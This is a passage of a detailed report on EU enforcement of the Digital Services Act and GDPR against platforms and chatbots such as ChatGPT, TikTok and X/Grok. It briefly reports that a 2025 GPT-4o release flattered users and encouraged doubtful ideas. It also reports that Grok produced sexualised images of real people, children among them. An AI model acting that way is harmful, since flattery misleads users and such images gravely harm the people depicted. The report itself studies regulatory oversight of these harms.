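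TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70 percent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated video on TikTok. Even a complete count would be of little use in judging the risk, because a cartoon of a dancing cat gets the same label as a fake speech by a prime minister. To assess the risk, TikTok would need to know how many harmful AI videos it had failed to label and how many people had watched them.

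Google went further by adding risks that come from using AI. It now considers people who turn to AI when they are thinking about suicide or self-harm, and users who form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. In these cases, the harm may arise in the conversation itself, and the chatbot's provider can hardly attribute such harm to content that other people posted or shared.

### What OpenAI's first assessment will have to cover

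OpenAI's first assessment, due by January 2027, will have to deal mainly with risks from its own system. It is still unclear how far the duty extends to chats that do not use web search. For the part of ChatGPT that does search, the four groups lead to questions such as these:

| Group in Article 34 | What OpenAI would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | How often ChatGPT recommends shops that sell counterfeit or dangerous goods |
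| Fundamental rights | How often it makes false statements about real people, and whether it relies on only a few publishers |
| Public debate, elections and security | How often it gives voters wrong dates or misrepresents a party's position |
| Gender-based violence, health, minors and well-being | How it answers children, people in crisis and people who have come to depend on it |

These questions will not surprise OpenAI, because in March 2024 the Commission asked Google, Microsoft and other companies how they were dealing with false answers from AI, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

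OpenAI must also examine the five factors. The model is surely a "relevant algorithmic system", and so are the software that ranks web pages for it and the filters that block certain answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations is a data practice, and it could affect the model's answers to someone who once mentioned an eating disorder.

Temu's fine suggests that general figures about chatbots will not be enough. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists in 18 countries to check about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT and three other assistants. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Models have since improved, so OpenAI could not rely on that percentage, but it could repeat the test with its current model in each of the EU's main languages.

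Estimating the likelihood of harm requires care, as the risk to people in crisis shows. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If the same share applied to the 185.6 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search each month, that would be about 280,000 people. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the two figures count different groups of users over different periods. ChatGPT does not necessarily harm these people, and some may get better help from it than they would have found alone. OpenAI would therefore have to assess the quality of the answers as well as the number of conversations.

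OpenAI will also have to decide which updates need a separate assessment. In April 2025, it released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged doubtful ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later admitted that its pre-release tests did not specifically check for this behaviour, although some testers had felt something was slightly wrong. A new default model that changes how ChatGPT responds to vulnerable people probably has a critical impact on the risk to them. If so, OpenAI must carry out an assessment before releasing the model, even if the next yearly assessment is only a month away.

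### Who decides what counts as a risk

One objection to Articles 34 and 35 is that companies assess themselves. The law sets out the four groups of risk, but companies define the specific risks, choose the scale and select the evidence. A company that finds a low risk also saves the cost of reducing it. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports also don't establish whether users are safe.

The Temu and AliExpress decisions answer part of this objection. The Commission did not accept either company's estimates and gathered its own evidence to test them. Because a bad assessment is itself a breach, a company risks a large fine if it chooses convenient data. Guidance can also narrow the companies' choices. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Snapchat's 2026 report adds two risks that reflect the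 Commission's expectations: children under 13 getting access to the app, and criminals recruiting children.

But these cases involve harms that an investigator can observe fairly directly, by buying a toy or recording what a feed shows. Harm to media pluralism cannot be observed this way. None of the findings in the table concerns elections, discrimination or free expression, and a company's own judgement about those risks is much more likely to stand. The objection is therefore weak for unsafe products but still fairly strong for risks to rights and public debate.

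### Disputed evidence of harm

Scientists disagree about how much social media harms young people. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and concluded that its arrival had worsened students' mental health.

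Neither study examined a feed like TikTok's. An average close to zero can also hide serious harm to a small group, and the Commission is mainly worried about minors and vulnerable adults. Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026) cites its own research on the feed, most recently in France, as evidence of toxic rabbit holes. Research on what a feed recommends can show that people see many similar videos, but a different kind of study is needed to find out how the videos affect them.

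The dispute matters less for Article 34 than for Article 35. Article 34 requires a company to assess "foreseeable" effects, so the Commission only has to show that TikTok ignored a plausible risk or relevant data, such as the time minors spend on the app at night, not that TikTok made anyone ill. If the Commission wants TikTok to redesign its feed under Article 35, however, it needs better evidence, because a measure must be proportionate to the harm and likely to reduce it.

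TikTok may already hold some of that evidence. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin cites, the company made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users would show how far the changes reduced such exposure. The Commission can demand the results, and if TikTok has them, it has little basis for objecting that the science is uncertain.

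### The effect on lawful speech

Critics also worry that vague duties will lead companies to suppress lawful speech. Article 34 mentions "negative effects on civic discourse" without defining them. A company that fears a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover might demote any post that could cause trouble, and the people who wrote those posts would have little say.

Politicians can make this worse. In August 2024, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to X's owner, Elon Musk, shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on the platform. Breton reminded Musk of X's duty to limit the spread of harmful content. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, but a less stubborn owner might have taken it as a warning not to hold the interview.

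*The Digital Services Act's Red Line* (Husovec, 2024) proposes that the Commission can require changes that do not depend on the opinion expressed, such as a different ranking method, but that only legislators can prohibit particular kinds of lawful content. The articles themselves also give free expression some protection, because a company must assess the risks to it and consider it when choosing its measures.

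Neither of the two fines comes close to this limit, since nobody has a right to sell toys that can suffocate children. Meta's scam advertisements also raise little difficulty, although careless filters could block honest advertisers too. The TikTok rabbit-hole case is harder because the videos are lawful.

Commission officials stress that they do not want TikTok to remove the videos. They would prefer that it rely less on viewing time and more on what users ask for, a change that would apply equally to videos about dieting, football and politics. Dispersion is riskier for speech, because TikTok has to decide which lawful subjects people should not see too often. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might want many videos by others in recovery, and software could easily misclassify these as the videos that made the illness worse.

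By calling dispersion ineffective, the Commission could push TikTok to apply it more strictly and to more subjects. The Commission could reduce that risk in a final decision by requiring TikTok to let users override dispersion and to measure how often it holds back videos they have explicitly asked for.

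## Checking the company's account from outside

A risk report is a company's own account of its service. The DSA allows three groups to test that account: auditors the company hires, researchers, and the Commission. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) traces the demand for such checks to doubts about whether the data platforms publish are reliable and complete.

### Yearly audits

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform or search engine to have an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, the DSA excludes firms that have recently done related consulting work for the company and bars fees that depend on the result.

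For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as Google (2025) explains in its response to its audit. If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company then has a month to adopt them or justify its refusal in writing.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from late 2025. KPMG is itself one of the main auditors. Auditors gave 19 services a negative overall opinion, although they found non-compliance with only 6 percent of individual duties, down from 11 percent a year earlier. One failed duty is normally enough for a negative overall opinion, so a company that fails one duty out of 80 normally gets the same overall result as one that fails 30.

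The percentages are not much better for comparing companies. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in 2024 but had the highest share of negative opinions in 2025. Its auditor gave opinions on whole articles of the DSA, and KPMG counted each opinion once for every duty in the article, so a single criticism could count several times.

In 2025, auditors gave no negative opinions on compliance with the rules for recommender systems. That autumn, the Amsterdam court found that Meta had broken two of those rules.

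Auditors can miss such problems because they often check paperwork. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether companies had documented procedures for assessing risks. In at least three audits, auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment but did not say that any particular feature should have had one. Auditors focus on procedures partly because the law sets no standard for a good assessment. Some companies define their own benchmarks, and *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) counts these among the reports' more useful disclosures.

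An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advises auditors, in many cases, not to give an opinion on a duty the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Companies can therefore escape an audit opinion on the duties where there is most reason to suspect a breach.

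X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and data practices affected the risks. X said it had assessed its data practices separately, but did not produce the document. It rejected FTI's recommendations on risk, partly because the Commission was still investigating, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The DSA allows companies to change auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient to keep their clients.

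FTI also audits Pornhub. Scott and Jahangir report that in 2026 it rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub refuses to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that users would move to less safe alternatives and that the checks could endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning, but an auditor cannot order a company to change, so the same finding can recur every year until the Commission acts.

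### Public data for researchers

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data that are already public on a very large service, such as posts, view counts or product listings. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU.

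*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the Commission interprets these conditions generously. Access must be free, and researchers don't need a university post or an address in the EU. They may study elections worldwide if this helps them understand the risks to European ones. They may also scrape the service, collecting its public pages automatically.

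Permission to access a platform's data does not guarantee that the data will be complete. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe a test with artificial accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded everything the two services sent to the accounts, then requested the same posts through the official research interfaces.

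Instagram's interface excluded 49.35 percent of the posts because the people who published them had too few followers. TikTok's interface supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser. The fields missing from the two interfaces included labels for AI-generated content and signs that the platform had demoted a post. Within weeks, between 17.7 and 23.3 percent of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they broke the rules.

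Ordinary users may see a different mix of posts than these accounts did, so the figure of 49.35 percent may not hold for them. The missing fields are a more general problem, because without them a researcher can study what people post and watch but learns little about how the platform treats that content.

### A request for internal data

Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see, such as records of what users clicked. Researchers have been able to use it only since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's delegated act, which supplements the DSA with detailed rules, took effect. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, applied for access that week.

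AlgorithmWatch's request concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The group fears that people will read the summary and stop visiting the news sites that supply the information. Its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group asked how many people go on to a website after a search and how many stay on Google's page.

Such a request goes through five steps:

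1. **Application.** The researchers describe the data they need, their reasons, their funding and their security measures. They can use an online portal that the Commission set up for this purpose, which Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes. They must belong to a research organisation, unlike those who want only public data.
2. **Assessment.** AlgorithmWatch applied to the German coordinator, which can make a first assessment. The final decision belongs to the Irish coordinator, because Google's main EU establishment is in Dublin. It has 80 working days, or about four months.
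3. **Formal request.** If the Irish coordinator approves, it gives the applicants the status of "vetted researchers" and sends Google a reasoned request for the data.
4. **Objection.** Google has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
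5. **Access.** Google supplies the data, possibly inside a secure system that the researchers cannot copy from. They must publish their results free of charge.

Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this study, but they reported no findings. Public totals of requests granted, refused or delayed are hard to find. KPMG's figures cover a period before the delegated act, when companies had received no such requests.

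The rules were due in February 2024, and AlgorithmWatch applied on the first day for data about chatbots before that June's European elections. But the procedure only began to work 20 months later, after the vote.

Click counts alone may not show whether AI Overviews reduce visits to websites. Suppose people visit a website after 60 percent of searches without a summary and 40 percent of searches with one. Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, which lead to fewer visits anyway, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. A fairer test would show the summary to a random half of the people who enter the same search. Companies often run such experiments, called A/B tests, before they launch a feature, and the delegated act mentions the test results as data that researchers may request.

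AlgorithmWatch also did not know whether Google had assessed the risks before launching AI Overviews. MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* reports that Google had sent the Commission an assessment before the EU launch.

### The Commission's own powers

The Commission can obtain more information than auditors or researchers can. Under Article 40(3), it can demand an explanation of how a company designed and tested its algorithms. During an inspection under Article 69, its officials can enter offices, copy records, question staff and require them to explain the algorithms. Under Article 72, it can order access to databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts, and require the company to preserve documents.

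With access to the system, the Commission can test a company's explanation of how it works. For example, a company might say that watching one dieting video hardly changes a teenager's feed. Experts could run the ranking system on 10,000 invented viewing histories, then add one dieting video to each history and run the system again. If the second set of feeds contained five times as many dieting videos, the company's explanation would be wrong.

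In January 2025, the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and ordered it to preserve records of future changes. It also requested access to some of X's commercial interfaces so it could examine directly how posts spread.

This work requires technical staff. The Commission relies partly on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which it opened in Seville in April 2023 as part of its research service. The centre's data scientists and social scientists analyse risk reports, design tests of algorithms and support inspections. It cannot impose fines itself. Much of its work on individual cases is confidential, so outsiders have little basis for judging how good it is.

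### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) sets out three breaches, which had lasted at least 27 months.

| Breach | Fine | What the Commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive design (Article 25) | €45 million | X kept the look of Twitter's old checkmark for "verified" accounts but greatly weakened the checks behind it |
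| Advertising archive (Article 39) | €35 million | The archive was slow and unreliable, and users could not search it by several criteria at once |
| Researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)) | €40 million | X rejected eligible researchers, delayed applications and prohibited scraping |

An outsider can test an advertising archive by collecting advertisements that people have seen and checking whether the archive contains them. Problems with researcher access are harder to prove from outside, because each applicant sees only their own rejection. The Commission interviewed researchers and obtained X's internal checklists and application records. Three employees had reviewed the applications alongside their other work. X approved none until 26 January 2024, almost five months after its duty to give researchers access began, and most rejections used a standard text that gave little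 explanation.

Marsh and Seiling report that X had accepted 4.7 percent of applications by May 2024. The low rate does not prove a breach, since some applicants may have been ineligible. X's reasons for rejecting applicants are stronger evidence. For example, it rejected two researchers only because they worked outside the EU. X's approach also affected successful applicants. One deliberately proposed a narrow project that X could hardly refuse, and X still asked three times for confirmation that it concerned election misinformation, not misinformation in general.

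X argued that its audit report showed the rules allowed different interpretations. The Commission replied that it does not have to accept the outcome of an audit "at face-value".

On 16 February 2026, X's companies and Elon Musk brought three court cases against the decision (heise, *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). One of the companies, X.AI Holdings, argues that it does not provide X and that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed (EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026). Those arguments mainly affect who has to pay, but the company also argues that the Commission interpreted Articles 39 and 40(12) too broadly. If the court agrees, researchers could lose access to other services too, since all very large services have the same duties. A coalition of researchers has asked to take part in the case (Samuel, *X's Data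 Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, 2026).

Meanwhile, X has to comply, and in July 2026 the Commission accepted its action plan for the archive and data access. The checkmarks have a separate procedure. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the main promises: a faster archive with better search, free access for eligible researchers, quicker decisions, and terms of service that no longer prohibit these researchers from scraping public data. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then have an outside audit.

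The European Board for Digital Services considered X's plan insufficient, particularly its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promises "appropriate volumes" of data without defining them, and that it could still block scraping by technical means. They propose that the auditor compare the data researchers receive with what users see. That would be a much better test than checking whether X has an application form, and the Commission could reasonably insist on it.

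### Applying these tools to a language model

Researchers and the Commission will be able to use these tools on ChatGPT once its strict duties begin, by January 2027. Its first audit may take place as much as a year later. The table shows how access will probably be divided for the parts of ChatGPT that the duties cover, though no regulator or court has yet confirmed this division.

| Material | Researcher without vetted status | Vetted researcher | Commission |
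|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Answers to the researcher's own prompts | Statistics on real conversations, perhaps samples without names | Conversation records, within the limits of data protection law |
| Citations | Websites cited in those answers | Citations and clicks across all users | The same, plus how the system selects its sources |
| Training data | What OpenAI publishes | Perhaps a breakdown by source or language | Records of sources and filtering, and possibly the data |
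| Internal tests | Published results | Results relevant to a systemic risk, unless OpenAI successfully objects | Full results and explanations from staff |

The first column is less certain than it looks, because a ChatGPT answer may not be "publicly accessible" under Article 40(12). Unlike a public post on X, it does not exist until someone asks for it, and then only that person sees it. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues for reading the phrase broadly, because researchers must in any case use only data that are necessary and proportionate. On that reading, OpenAI could not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from sending questions automatically. This seems sensible, since anyone can type the same questions by hand.

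A researcher could use a script to ask ChatGPT 300 questions about an election in 24 languages, ten times each, and check the 72,000 answers for wrong dates or invented candidates. They would have to use the ChatGPT service itself, because the models OpenAI sells to developers may have different instructions and search tools. If 2 percent of the answers were wrong, the researcher still wouldn't know how many voters had asked such questions. Only OpenAI has that information, so the researcher would need vetted access to its data to estimate the harm.

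Citations can also mislead, because a model may cite a page without relying on it. Testing this requires removing the page from the search results and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers usually cannot do this inside ChatGPT, but the Commission could require OpenAI to run the test.

Training data are probably the hardest material to obtain, and OpenAI could object that its choice of sources is a trade secret. The data may also be less useful than people expect, because even a complete copy would not show which documents led to a particular answer. But a breakdown of the data by language could explain why the model makes more mistakes in Maltese than in English.

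Internal tests are probably the most valuable material. If OpenAI compared two versions of a model on conversations about self-harm, the results would show whether the company knew that the newer one was worse. But a vetted researcher has to know enough about such a test to request it. Companies must publish an overview of the data they hold, though it might not mention a test that an engineer ran once and abandoned.

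A researcher could probably not obtain the model's parameters, because OpenAI would have a strong argument that releasing them endangers security. They also could not use Article 40 to study a model that OpenAI keeps inside the company, or a chatbot that the Commission has not designated, such as Anthropic's Claude. If OpenAI has deleted the model that gave a dangerous answer, nobody can test it again. The Commission can prevent this by ordering the company to keep records, but it has to act before OpenAI deletes the model.

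## Enforcing the two laws

A regulator that finds a breach can act only if it has jurisdiction, and its decision may then be challenged in court. The Rome court overturned Italy's fine on OpenAI because it held that the case should have gone to Ireland.

### Who decides

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority under the GDPR for most of the largest technology companies, because they have their main EU offices in Ireland. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB votes on the dispute, and the DPC must follow the result. In 2023, for example, the DPC did not propose to fine Meta for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, but the EDPB required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

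Ireland would dominate enforcement of the DSA too if the European Commission did not have the exclusive power over systemic-risk duties described in Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. In early November 2026, the Commission listed 28 designated services, and the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was the national coordinator for 17 of them, including ChatGPT, TikTok and X. The Irish regulator can still enforce the DSA's ordinary duties against those 17 services unless the Commission takes over.

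The same conduct can therefore come before several authorities. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice allowed regulators outside data protection to consider whether a company had broken the GDPR, provided they cooperate with the data protection authorities. De Hert and Hajduk argue in *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence* (2024) that overlapping powers can strengthen enforcement, but they find only scattered rules on how the authorities should work together. Without such rules, two regulators could each wait for the other to act.

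### Urgent orders, complaints and damages

A final decision can take years, so both laws allow temporary orders. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, an authority that does not lead a case can still act within its own country for up to three months if people urgently need protection. Italy's data protection authority did not need this exception to act against ChatGPT or DeepSeek, because neither provider had an office in the EU at the time.

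Under Article 70 of the DSA, the Commission can order interim measures if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and users face an urgent risk of serious damage. In April 2024, it told TikTok that it intended to use this power against the rewards in TikTok Lite, and TikTok suspended them two days later. The Commission's case list to November 2026 includes no case in which it imposed interim measures.

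Anyone whose data a company misuses can complain to a data protection authority, and can go to court if the authority does not report on the complaint within three months. Under the DSA, the European Commission does not have to decide each user's complaint about a very large service, but it can use complaints as evidence. For example, its case on Meta's scam advertisements drew on complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators had passed on.

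People can also claim damages in national courts under both laws. For GDPR claims, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the harm need not be serious but that the claimant must prove it. A single successful claim costs a large company very little. The court in Bayreuth, for example, awarded €3,000. A collective action could cost far more, since €100 for each of a million users would total €100 million. An EU directive from 2020 lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups under both laws. Knoke, Riede and colleagues point out in *DSA decoded #1* that private claims complicate enforcement of the DSA. A company can face a court order on a duty before the Commission has reached a decision, as Meta did in Amsterdam.

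In November 2025, the EU adopted a procedural regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases. From April 2027, the lead authority will normally have 15 months to complete an investigation, with up to 12 more in complex cases. A simpler procedure will have a 12-month limit. The regulation also standardizes complainants' and companies' rights to present their side of the case, which now vary by country.

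### How long the cases take

The table covers the main DSA cases that concern algorithms, and a few others for comparison. The last column gives the number of months from the opening of proceedings to the outcome, or to 5 December 2026 for cases still open.

| Company and subject | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access | 18 Dec 2023 | 12 Jul 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 Dec 2025 | 24 |
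| AliExpress: illegal products | 14 Mar 2024 | 18 Jun 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 Jul 2026 | 28 |
| Temu: risk assessment | 31 Oct 2024 | 28 Jul 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 19 |
| TikTok: rewards in TikTok Lite | 22 Apr 2024 | None | Commitments, 5 Aug 2024 | 3 |
| AliExpress: recommender transparency and other duties | 14 Mar 2024 | None | Commitments, 18 Jun 2025 | 15 |
| TikTok: advertising archive | 19 Feb 2024 | 15 May 2025 | Commitments, 5 Dec 2025 | 22 |
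| Meta: reporting and complaints tools | 30 Apr 2024 | 24 Oct 2025 | Commitments, 30 Nov 2026 | 31 |
| TikTok: addictive design | 19 Feb 2024 | 6 Feb 2026 | None yet | 34 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | 30 Apr 2024 | 3 Dec 2026 | None yet | 31 |
| X: Grok | 26 Jan 2026 | None yet | None yet | 10 |

The cases that ended in fines took 24 months on average, and two open cases have already lasted longer than any of those. Cases that end in commitments are not always quicker. Meta's took 31 months, although the main change was simple. Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four more months to make the changes. The TikTok Lite case was quick because TikTok had already given up the rewards.

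GDPR cases on AI have produced temporary orders much faster. Italy restricted ChatGPT ten days after the data leak and DeepSeek within days of first questioning the company, but its final decisions were no faster than the Commission's. It fined OpenAI 19 months after the first order, and the Rome court annulled the fine 16 months later. The fine on Replika's developer took a little over two years.

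A fine can also be hard to collect. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI more than €90 million in total. This American company sells searches of a database of faces that it copied from the web. It disputes that the GDPR applies to it, and because it has no office in the EU, the authorities have had little to seize.

### The size of the penalties

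Both laws set the maximum fine as a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceilings are:

| Law and breach | Maximum | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: basic principles, legal basis or people's rights | 4% | €400 million |
| GDPR: impact assessments and data protection by design | 2% | €200 million |
| DSA: breach of a duty | 6% | €600 million |
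| DSA: incorrect or misleading information | 1% | €100 million |
| DSA: continued failure to comply | 5% of average daily turnover | About €1.4 million a day |

For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the GDPR replaces the 4 percent limit with a fixed limit of €20 million, which is higher.

The DSA allows higher fines than the GDPR, but the largest DSA fine so far is less than half of Meta's €1.2 billion GDPR fine. The Commission bases the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). Temu's €200 million fine was about 0.4 percent of the roughly $54 billion in revenue that its parent company, PDD, reported for 2024.

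The maximum fine also depends on which companies' turnover counts. Coimisiún na Meán believes that Elon Musk has "decisive influence" over X, according to The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X* (2026). If a regulator can treat Musk's companies as one business, the maximum fine on X could be many times higher.

The two maximum fines add up to €1 billion for the company in the table, but the regulators could not simply impose both. In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the Court of Justice ruled that two authorities may punish the same conduct under laws with different aims only if they coordinate and the total penalty is proportionate.

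### Grok's training data

xAI, the AI company Musk founded, makes the chatbot Grok and took over X in 2025. Both laws apply to Grok's use on X, and regulators have used each of them.

X trained Grok on the public posts of its users in Europe. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the High Court under section 134 of the country's Data Protection Act, which lets the regulator seek a court order when people urgently need protection. X then agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. No lead authority had taken such court action before, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

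In September, X agreed to keep this promise permanently, and the court struck out the case (Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024)). The DPC had stopped the processing within weeks, but no judge had decided whether the processing was lawful. It therefore asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models in general, which became Opinion 28/2024.

In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had used the posts lawfully and transparently. Twenty months later, the commission had not announced a decision.

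EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), citing Politico, reports that X later also trained models on information that the AI agent Grok Bot had gathered about other people. X stopped in November 2026 after the DPC asked it to.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) often works this way, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* covers five years of this kind of AI supervision. On 4 December 2026, the DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that people's AI agents could read. Someone who wrote to a friend with such an agent would probably never have known that their messages were being used for training.

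Early pressure like this can protect people before training starts, which a fine two years later cannot do. But the DPC did not name the companies or publish their commitments, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies keep them. Negotiated commitments also don't set a rule for anyone else.

### The sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them or put them in a sexualised pose. Some of the people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample of 20,000 images, so it is better understood as an estimate than as a minimum.

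In January 2026, X restricted the feature, announcing that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network, and whether it sent the Commission a separate assessment before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended its 2023 investigation to cover X's plan to use Grok to rank posts. It promised to investigate "as a matter of priority" (IT-Online). It can impose interim measures if X's own changes are insufficient (The Paypers, *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*).

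Three weeks later, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its own inquiry into the images. It is examining whether X had a legal basis, whether it built data protection into the feature, and whether it carried out the required impact assessment.

| Regulator and subject | Started | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DPC: court action on training data | August 2024 | Ended in September 2024 with X's permanent undertaking |
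| DPC: inquiry into training data | April 2025 | No decision announced |
| Commission: X's recommender systems | December 2023, extended in January 2026 | No preliminary findings on this part |
| Commission: risks of Grok on X | January 2026 | No preliminary findings |
| DPC: inquiry into sexualised images | February 2026 | No decision announced |

Both regulators want to know whether X considered the dangers before it released the feature, so X could have broken both laws by failing to do one assessment. The laws protect different people, however. The GDPR applies to an altered photograph of a real woman because it contains her personal data, but it would not normally apply to a sexualised image of a child who does not exist. The DSA covers the spread of both kinds of image if they are illegal, and also requires X to consider the effect on people who see them.

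### Whether X had to assess Grok

Vergnolle found that none of X's first three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. The first report was due in August 2023, before X had deployed the chatbot, so its omission means little. The omissions in the later two are harder to excuse, because X was using Grok by 2024. It used the chatbot to generate text and images and to add context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

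Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and the three variants of Grok. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system" under Article 34(1) of the DSA, and that X had to assess its risks either way. Otherwise, a company could leave its riskiest feature out of its report by calling that feature a separate service.

Her argument is very strong for the Grok account on X, which answered requests and posted the altered photographs there. It is weaker for the standalone Grok app, because people can upload images to X from any other generator too, and X does not have to assess each of those systems.

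X does not appear to have explained publicly why it left Grok out. Its 2026 report comes closest to an explanation. Scott and Jahangir found that the report treats fake intimate images mostly as something people make outside X. That does not account for the images users made with Grok, which is built into X.

Vergnolle also criticises what the earlier reports did cover. They treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting children's access. Age checks do not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads, since the child may never have used X. One report also rated child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate.

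The Commission could decide its case on Grok's functions within X without defining what a related system is, by finding only that X had to assess those functions before launch. This narrower decision would be easier to defend in court. But it would also leave OpenAI free to argue that ChatGPT's conversations without web search fall outside its duties, so Vergnolle wants the Commission to define the term clearly.

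She regards the case as a test of the whole DSA, because the illegality of child abuse images is hardly in doubt. If the Commission cannot act effectively here, it will probably struggle with disinformation or addictive design. The reverse does not follow. A fine on X would be weak evidence that the law works for lawful content, where the Commission has to prove harm and protect free expression. (The AI Act's ban on "nudification" tools, which began to apply in the week she wrote, raises a separate question about new rules.)

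### What the EU courts have decided

EU judges have so far supported the Commission on designation. Zalando, a German fashion retailer that also lets other sellers use its site, argued that only people who saw those sellers' offers should count as users. In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected this argument because Zalando could not show which of its more than 83 million users had seen those offers.

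The counting method still matters to the company because the Commission lists 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business but 26.8 million for other sellers' content, which is well below the threshold of 45 million. The judgment may also affect smaller chatbots. A company that wants to count only users of its search function will need records that separate them from its other users.

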